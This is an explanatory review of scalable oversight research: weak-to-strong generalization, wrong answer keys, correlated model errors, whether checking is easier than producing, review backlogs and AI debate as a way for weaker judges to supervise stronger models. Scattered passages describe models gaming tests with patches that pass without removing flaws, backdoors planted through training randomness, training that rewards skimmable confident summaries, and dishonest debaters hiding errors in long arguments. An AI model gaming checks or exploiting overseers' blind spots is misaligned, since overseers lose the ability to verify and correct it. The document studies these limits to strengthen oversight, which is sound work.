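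A student can also fit the labels without learning what the supervisor meant by them. Suppose a programmer reads a thousand programs and marks each one "safe" or "unsafe". The student might learn to predict which programs are safe, or which ones look safe to the programmer. The second fits the labels better because it also matches the programmer's mistakes. OpenAI described the critical question as whether the student will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" on problems the supervisor can't solve.

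The language experiments give some hope, because students often did learn the intended task. Ideas such as "true" and "false" had probably appeared so often in pretraining that they were easier to learn than a small model's particular mistakes. Results were much worse for preferences between chatbot answers, and Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent that task as clearly. "Safe" could be as easy to learn as "true", or as hard as those preferences. EleutherAI adds that a student that keeps training on its own corrected labels may drift towards whichever idea is easiest for it to learn, even if that idea is unrelated to the task.

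### Gains the supervisor cannot confirm

Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example, which scores 60 on 100 true-or-false questions, has a student that scores 78 by getting the same 60 right and 18 more. The supervisor is wrong on those 18, so if it marks the student by comparing answers with its own, it will count all 18 as mistakes and give the student 82. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers, including its errors, would get 100. As the student improves, a supervisor that checks this way will wrongly correct it more often.

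The student's reasons may not help, because in most of these experiments it doesn't give any. The supervisor provides a label or a probability, and the student learns to produce the same kind of output, without being trained to explain why it disagrees. People can more easily follow the methods that produce such students. Wen, Qiu and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand and check if agents are trained only to raise a score.

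An overseer would also struggle to notice a failure. A student that lost 18 of the supervisor's correct answers and gained none would score only 42, but grading it against the supervisor's answers would give the same 82. Jeon and colleagues needed correct labels to discover that students had become worse than their supervisors on 11 kinds of corrupted image. EleutherAI concludes that people would need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that a student had generalized as intended. In *OpenAI superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI paper, a commenter raises the same difficulty about a superhuman AI researcher that has to settle philosophical questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

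## Can a supervisor tell that the learner has become better?

A supervisor can't use her own answers to tell that a learner has become better than she is, so researchers usually grade the learner against a separate answer key. But people write answer keys too, and once the learner knows more than those people, researchers using the key will mark some of the learner's correct answers wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

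Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them. A perfect learner scores 90. A copycat that gets 85 of the other 90 questions right and repeats all ten of the key's errors scores 95. Anyone who chooses by score will choose the copycat, even though it is wrong on 15 questions and the perfect learner is wrong on none.

This happens only if a learner can predict the key's errors. Random errors lower all good learners' scores by about the same amount, so the best one usually still comes first. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, rising to about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked overall. But on the mislabeled pictures, larger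 models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the labelers' systematic mistakes.

Harder tests can have far worse answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to examine 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics tests. The physicists blamed the questions or reference answers for 194 of them, the grading for 95 and the model for 19. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the physicists had removed 86 flawed questions out of 202.

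Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test run by Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case in which several models gave the right answer to a problem as written, but the mathematicians who wrote the problem had misstated it.

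Disagreement between models and an answer key can show people where to look for errors in the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly" and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam. This method misses any error that the models share with the key. Ansari and colleagues' review of Humanity's Last Exam covered only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so it too would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model had matched.

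### Who is right when they disagree?

Without an answer key, a supervisor can only compare the learner's answers with her own. Suppose she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the learner is right on 90%, and their errors are independent.

| | Learner right | Learner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | 72% | 8% |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 18% | 2% |

The supervisor and the learner disagree on 8 + 18 = 26% of questions, and the learner is right on 18/26, or about 69%, of those. If the supervisor always defers to the learner, 10% of the final answers are wrong, compared with 20% if she always overrules it. If she chose correctly in every disagreement, only the 2% on which both are wrong would remain, but nothing in a disagreement shows her which of them is wrong.

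The supervisor can't tell from how often they disagree whether she or the learner is better overall. They would disagree on 26% of questions if she were right 90% of the time and the learner 80%, or the reverse. Overconfidence makes this worse, because a supervisor who believes she is right 95% of the time would calculate from the same 26% that the learner is right only 77% of the time.

A third opinion can help. Let c be twice the share of questions on which two people or models agree, minus one. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, then

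c = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose a colleague who is right 70% of the time answers the same questions. The supervisor and learner agree on 74%, the learner and colleague on 66%, and the supervisor and colleague on 62%, which gives c values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The supervisor's and colleague's accuracies then cancel out:

(2 × learner's accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The learner's accuracy is therefore 90%, assuming it does better than guessing. We can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers.

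But the calculation fails if the colleague learned from the same textbooks as the supervisor and makes many of the same mistakes. Suppose the two agree on 80% of questions, while all three accuracies stay the same. The formula then gives an accuracy of 75% for the learner and 97% for the supervisor, even though the learner is more accurate than the supervisor or the colleague.

### Two worlds with the same data

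In the parcel example, the same labels and the same learner could mean a large improvement or a large loss, depending on what the parcels really weighed. Li and Cai proved that this kind of uncertainty can remain even with unlimited unlabeled data. They constructed two worlds that can't be told apart without the correct answers, and showed that learning from the same supervisor reduces error in one and increases it in the other.

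In a simplified version of their construction, a clerk uses the route and the day to predict how many hours late each delivery will be, with negative numbers for early ones. The learner can use only the route, northern or southern, so it gives every delivery on a route the average of the clerk's two labels for that route.

| Delivery | Clerk's label | Learner's answer | Truth in world A | Truth in world B |
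|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, weekday | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| North, weekend | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| South, weekday | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| South, weekend | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

If the four kinds of delivery are equally common, the clerk's mean squared error in world A is 2.25 and the learner's is 3.25, so the company should keep using the clerk. In world B the clerk's error is 10.25 and the learner's is 7.25, so the company should switch. The clerk's labels and the learner's answers are the same in both worlds, so collecting more of them would not help the company tell which world it is in. Any method that relies on them alone will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

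One arrival time could settle the question. If a northern weekday delivery arrives an hour and a half late, this is world A, and if it arrives an hour and a half early, it is world B. Real deliveries also vary for other reasons, such as traffic, so the company would need several. Li and Cai showed that the number of correct labels needed to decide whether the learner improves on its supervisor grows in proportion to

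(σ² / γ²) × log(1/δ)

where σ measures the random variation in the labels, γ is the size of the gain or loss, and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong decision. A difference half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. Reducing the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1% only doubles the number.

Deciding about many supervisors at once can take more labels, depending on how different the decisions are. In Li and Cai's simulations, 100 to 110 labels were enough for two to 256 decisions that depended on the same missing fact. When the decisions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749 as the number of decisions grew. The proofs cover a simple class of learners and errors measured by squared difference, so these numbers don't show how many labels a large language model would need.

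The labels must also cover the cases that matter. If one delivery in 100 crosses a mountain pass, a random sample of 100 deliveries has a 37% chance of including no such crossings.

To find out whether the learner is better than she is, a supervisor needs correct answers only where the two disagree, since they score the same everywhere else. In the earlier example, the learner should win about 35 of 50 disagreements. If the two were equally good, the learner would win that many less than 1% of the time.

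Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of correct labels needed to evaluate the model by more than half.

### Finding correct answers

A supervisor can check some answers by waiting to see what happens. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow, however skilled the forecaster is. But a city may wait 30 years to learn whether it built its flood wall high enough. Outcomes also often show only the results of the option that was chosen. For example, a bank finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have.

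Experts can supply answers sooner, but they are few and have limited time. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 problems in one physics test because they lacked experts in the right subfields. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. Grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline. Even with unlimited time, experts can't provide a reliable answer key for questions beyond their own ability.

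No expert is needed to judge a contest between two models when rules decide the winner. The contest shows which model is better, but not whether either is right. If both models have the same blind spot, playing each other won't expose it, as happened with ring-shaped groups in Go. If a person picks the winner instead, the contest partly measures which model is more persuasive.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking a model for answers that can't all be right. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his criminal record. People can recognise such mistakes without knowing the best chess move or the right bail decision. However, a model that is consistently wrong passes all these checks.

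### From easy questions to hard ones

People can also train a model on questions they can answer and hope it does well on those they can't. Some evidence suggests this can work. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions closed 70% to 100% of the gap between a model with no such training and one trained on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers trained a *verifier*, a model that judges solutions, on only the three easiest levels of a five-level set of mathematics problems. They then used it to train another model, which could outperform models trained directly on all five levels.

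Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker results when they used a finer measure of difficulty. They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if the question is one point easier. The researchers divided each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighboring levels and sometimes made a model worse on distant ones.

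Human ratings of difficulty also had little relation to what was hard for the models. A supervisor who checks the questions that look easy to her may therefore get a nearly random mixture of questions that are easy and hard for the model. That might make her sample more representative than she expects, but it also means she can't tell how different the remaining questions are from those she checked.

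These experiments all needed correct answers to the hard questions to measure success. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* acknowledges that this limited the study to questions people had already labeled reliably, and that the models might have memorized some of the answers. A supervisor without answers to the hard questions has to assume that the pattern continues.

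### Hiding the answers from the supervisor

Researchers can also test the supervisor. In a *sandwiching* experiment, they choose a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

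In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. They also answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to consult. They could discuss each question with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

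| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. Some asked it about each option in a separate conversation to see whether its answers conflicted. Others asked it for a quotation they could look up in the story.

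But the participants were poor at noticing the failures that remained. On exam questions, the assistant raised their accuracy from 57% to 75% and their average confidence from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. With their votes combined, the participants were 99% confident on 84 of the 100 exam questions but right on only 81% of those, so they had almost no doubt about roughly 16 wrong answers.

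The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This let them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, although their accuracy barely improved over time. On each task, Bowman and colleagues left out the best of the five participants because that person had outperformed the assistant without its help. This kept the assistant's ability between that of the non-experts and the experts, but it may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be to a typical group.

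*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to longer tasks. People who can't fully specify or check a piece of software guide a model that builds it, and an expert who took no part in building it evaluates the result. The experiment measures how close the non-experts come to what expert supervision would have achieved. This design needs experts who are better judges than the model, so it can't directly test supervision of a model that has surpassed the experts too.

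### When agreement is weak evidence

Supervisors often take agreement between several models as a sign that an answer is right, but models that share mistakes also agree. Goel and colleagues measured the overlap with a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 91% instead, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer. By this measure, more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes among the 130 language models tested, even when they came from different developers.

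The similarity also affects how models grade each other. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges tended to favor models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the models being graded.

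*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models were more likely to share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine AI judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

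Flawed answer keys may exaggerate these figures. If nine models give the right answer and the key is wrong, all nine appear to have made the same mistake. As models improve, errors in the key may account for a larger share of their apparent errors. This could explain part of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, but distinguishing errors in the key from mistakes the models share again requires correct answers.

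Shared mistakes between a supervisor and a learner have the same effect. Suppose again that the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the learner 90%, but that the learner is wrong only on questions the supervisor also gets wrong. They now disagree on 10% of questions, compared with 26% when their errors were independent, and the learner is right every time they disagree. But the share of questions on which both are wrong has risen from 2% to 10%, so when they agree, they are right 89% of the time instead of 97%.

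## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A supervisor who compares a learner's answers with her own has to be able to answer the questions herself, but checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who could never finish a hard Sudoku can confirm in a minute that a completed grid has the digits 1 to 9 in every row, column and box. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works properly is quick. If most tasks are like this, people can keep overseeing systems that outperform them.

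### Puzzles with short proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. Imagine seating 100 wedding guests at two tables under 200 rules such as "Ann, Ben and Carol must not all sit together". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that is always fast on large versions of the problem. But anyone can check a finished seating plan by going through the 200 rules.

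The seating plan is a *certificate*, extra information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. Problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates form the class NP, and problems that a computer can solve quickly form the class P. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. A formal proof is also a certificate, although it may be so long that only a computer can check it.

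A "no" answer is harder to confirm. If the wedding planner says that no arrangement satisfies all the rules, showing that one arrangement fails doesn't prove that the others do. Overseers often need to confirm such claims, for example that a program has no security holes.

### Leike's case for checking AI research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. If evaluating this research is easier than doing it, people can have AI systems produce most of it and evaluate the results themselves. Leike argued that evaluation is also easier in many other fields. Football fans can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and companies judge their employees with a small fraction of the effort the jobs take.

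His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Chance could explain much of that agreement, since committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees could also have agreed because they made the same mistakes. Leike claims only that reviewers can recognise a paper that belongs at NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance human knowledge.

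He added that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem could not convince the others.

Leike also named exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He warned that work designed to deceive could be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that a program is malicious can't safely run it to find out, and rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

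### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people conclude too much from the puzzles. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The puzzles therefore show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy in the first place.

His counterexample concerns programs that *halt*, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

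A commenter replied that a customer can refuse work that is too hard to check. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. This works for borderline cases, but not against a supplier who looks for flaws that the customer won't think to question.

In the same discussion, one participant granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but argued that people can easily confirm a particular flaw once someone points it out. Another objected that finding and fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. Both points are sound, because a working attack is a short proof that a program is unsafe, but there is usually no equally short proof that it is safe. The first participant's point is the basis for using AI critics to help human overseers.

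Wentworth also disputes the evidence from shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his refrigerator or desk chair, he would find a fault he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way. A commenter had the opposite experience, and usually discovered clever features when learning more about popular products. Neither gives a count of such products, and someone replied in the discussion that the question is testable but very costly to test.

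People who disagree about whether checking is easier may also have different standards in mind. Most buyers can tell whether a refrigerator keeps food cold, which may be all they need to know, but far fewer could tell whether it was the best one they could have bought.

### Four answers to check

An answer is easiest to check if it has a short certificate, if people know what standard it must meet, and if feedback arrives in time to act on it.

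| Answer | Short certificate? | Known standard? | Feedback in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of a large number | Yes, the factors themselves | Yes | Yes, immediately |
| A patch for a security flaw | For one attack, but not for all | Mostly | From tests, but not for routes they miss |
| A medical recommendation | Rarely | Partly, since patients want different things | Sometimes, after weeks or years |
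| A 20-year energy plan | No | People disagree about it | Mostly too late |

Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the same task with two 1,000-digit primes, where checking the answer takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible. However, a commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that checking can also be harder than producing. Someone can multiply two primes, hand over only the product and claim that it has exactly two prime factors. The overseer would then have to factor the number to check the claim, unless she insisted on seeing the factors too.

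Suppose a bank's website lets customers transfer −$100, which takes money from the recipient. Anyone can confirm the flaw by trying such a transfer on a test copy of the site. A patch that makes the website refuse negative amounts will pass the same test, but the bank's phone app may still accept them.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes similar problems in patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious vulnerabilities. The models had a low success rate, and they often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw or added fragile code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may write better patches, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring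 a check's error rate whenever the model changes.

A doctor can quickly check whether a dose is safe and whether two drugs interact badly. Checking that a treatment was the best choice is much harder. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a stroke over ten years from 10% to 8%. A patient who takes it and stays well might have stayed well without it. A trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where researchers can often check an answer immediately and almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

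A strategic plan, such as one for energy, has to cope with whatever happens to prices, technology and politics. If each year can unfold in three ways, the first ten years alone have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories, and a plan's success in one is little evidence that it would succeed in the others.

Hindsight may not help much either. A comment on Wentworth's second essay describes a hypothetical case in which 100 workers build an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and the worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether the connector was to blame. Overseers can still check parts of a plan, such as its budget and its forecasts for the first year. Early milestones also provide some feedback while there is time to change the plan.

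### Checking without the knowledge

The wedding example assumes that the person checking the plan already knows the rules. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned facts that people haven't. For example, a system that has learned from a million scans which shadows become tumours may be unable to give a short proof to a doctor who hasn't seen those scans.

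GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives an early measure of how much missing knowledge matters. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that the answers would be hard to find online. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they averaged more than 30 minutes per question and could use the web freely. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for questions they later identified as flawed.

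These scores measure something close to checking, because the right answer was among the four options and people only had to recognise it. Guessing alone would score 25%. The non-experts did about as well as someone who recognised the right answer on 12% of the questions and guessed on the rest, and the experts did about as well as someone who recognised it on 53% and guessed on the rest. The questions were deliberately difficult, so neither figure applies to ordinary professional work.

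Better presentation doesn't necessarily make up for missing knowledge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

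People who can't identify the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgments like this to evaluate models without an answer key. In the simplest case, each question has K options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. Then

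model's error rate = (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the expert rules out the model's answer)

Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model then has a one-in-three chance of being the option ruled out, so if the expert rules out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model is wrong on about 30%. But real experts don't choose at random, and this estimate will be too low if the model's mistakes mostly fall outside their fields.

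### Too many answers

Even an easy check fails when there are more outputs than people can review. Suppose one output in 20 is wrong, and a reviewer can read 1,000 outputs a week and catches 99% of the errors in those she reads. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a week, she misses about one error every two weeks. If it produces 10,000, she misses about 450 a week, nearly all of them in outputs she never read.

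Software security already has this problem. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find and fix flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's figures from November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
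|---|---|
| Found by the project | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

At one hour per finding, one person would need about 18 years of full-time work to check them all.

Sources differ on the number of fixes. Anthropic (2026) says it has disclosed 5,087 flaws, of which 629 have patches to its knowledge. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's higher count of fixes includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies fix in their own software. Even by Anthropic's count, only about 12% of the disclosed flaws have patches. Some of the delay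 comes from writing and releasing the fixes, but Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

Many reports also turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But those were only about 17% of all the findings, and the figure counts duplicates as valid. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving those maintainers to do the checking.

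Scientists report a similar backlog. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments. The scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

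The survey also gives Leike's argument some support. Among scientists who save time with AI, 54% spend a quarter or less of the saved time checking its output, so for them checking seems to take much less time than doing the work. The other 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey doesn't show how many errors those checks catch.

### What overseeing does to overseers

Checking depends on skills that people may lose when machines do the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

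The researchers cite evidence that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also cite evidence that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents often assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. In a study of essay writing they cite, people who used a language model had reduced brain connectivity.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. If a tired overseer skims a plan and approves it, and developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next overseer will then have even less reason to look closely.

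Their paper is a review and an argument, so it adds no new measurements and presents this feedback loop as a possibility. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure how well someone can spot a faulty plan. Tiredness and lost skill also need different remedies, since a break can restore attention but not knowledge that someone has forgotten or never learned.

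Mitchell and colleagues question some people's expectation that users will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. More encouragingly, professional Go players' moves improved after superhuman programs became available. But these players still choose their own moves in competition, so they keep practising the skill they need to judge the program's moves, while someone who only approves an agent's work gets no such practice.

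Scientists also seem to direct some of their attention where it is most needed. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests. Among similar requests, they followed up more often on those that called for more expertise. A follow-up could be a check, but it could also be a request for clarification or revision. These figures also don't measure whether the scientists' own skills changed.

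Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and that they regularly do the work without the AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the overseer notices them. Suppose an overseer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally easy to spot, there were probably about 50, and she missed about 20. But people have to write the planted errors, so this test can't measure how often she misses mistakes that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

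## Does help from other AI systems let people judge stronger models?

An overseer who can't find the mistake in a model's answer can often confirm it once someone points it out, so a second AI system might help her judge the model. But she then also has to decide whether to believe the second system.

### Debate, consultancy and critique

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to judge two statements about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The first was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The second was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the flights weren't viable. The first is correct, but a judge who knows little about aviation may not know that.

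In a *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers:

1. Both write an opening argument. The first says that the United States prohibited civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973 because of sonic booms, and that Concorde, a British-French jet, began carrying passengers in 1976. The second says that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.
2. Each reads the other's argument and replies. The first can now ask how Concorde fits the second's story.
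3. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge chooses an answer. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks it questions. A model arguing for the second statement has no reason to mention Concorde, and the judge may not know to ask about it.

In *critique*, one model gives an answer and another describes its flaws. If the answer is that supersonic flights weren't viable, the critic can reply that Concorde carried passengers for years, which gives the judge one fact to look up.

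### Why an opponent helps, and when a flaw stays hidden

An opponent can save the judge a long search. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one. If she checks 20 at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the conflict. An opponent who wants her to reject the schedule can name the speaker with two talks at noon, which she can quickly confirm. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018, expected honest debaters to have the advantage because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

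But the opponent has to find the flaw first. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably contains an error. Yet when the judge asks about any particular step, an honest opponent has to admit that it is almost certainly right. Researchers call this problem *obfuscated arguments*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a newer form of debate designed to reduce the risk but does not test it.

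Dividing a long argument among many judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

More checking also makes the judge reject more true claims. Suppose each check catches a false claim 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 2% of the time, and the judge accepts a claim only if it passes every check. With five checks, she accepts 33% of false claims and 90% of true ones. With 20 checks, she accepts 1% of false claims but just 67% of true ones. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a person with limited time can keep both kinds of error low. They tested their ideas only on language models, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out such checks.

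### When people judged debates

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, including exoplanets, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement, read the debate or questioned the consultant, and then chose again.

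| Method | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% → 73% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% → 68% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% → 57% |
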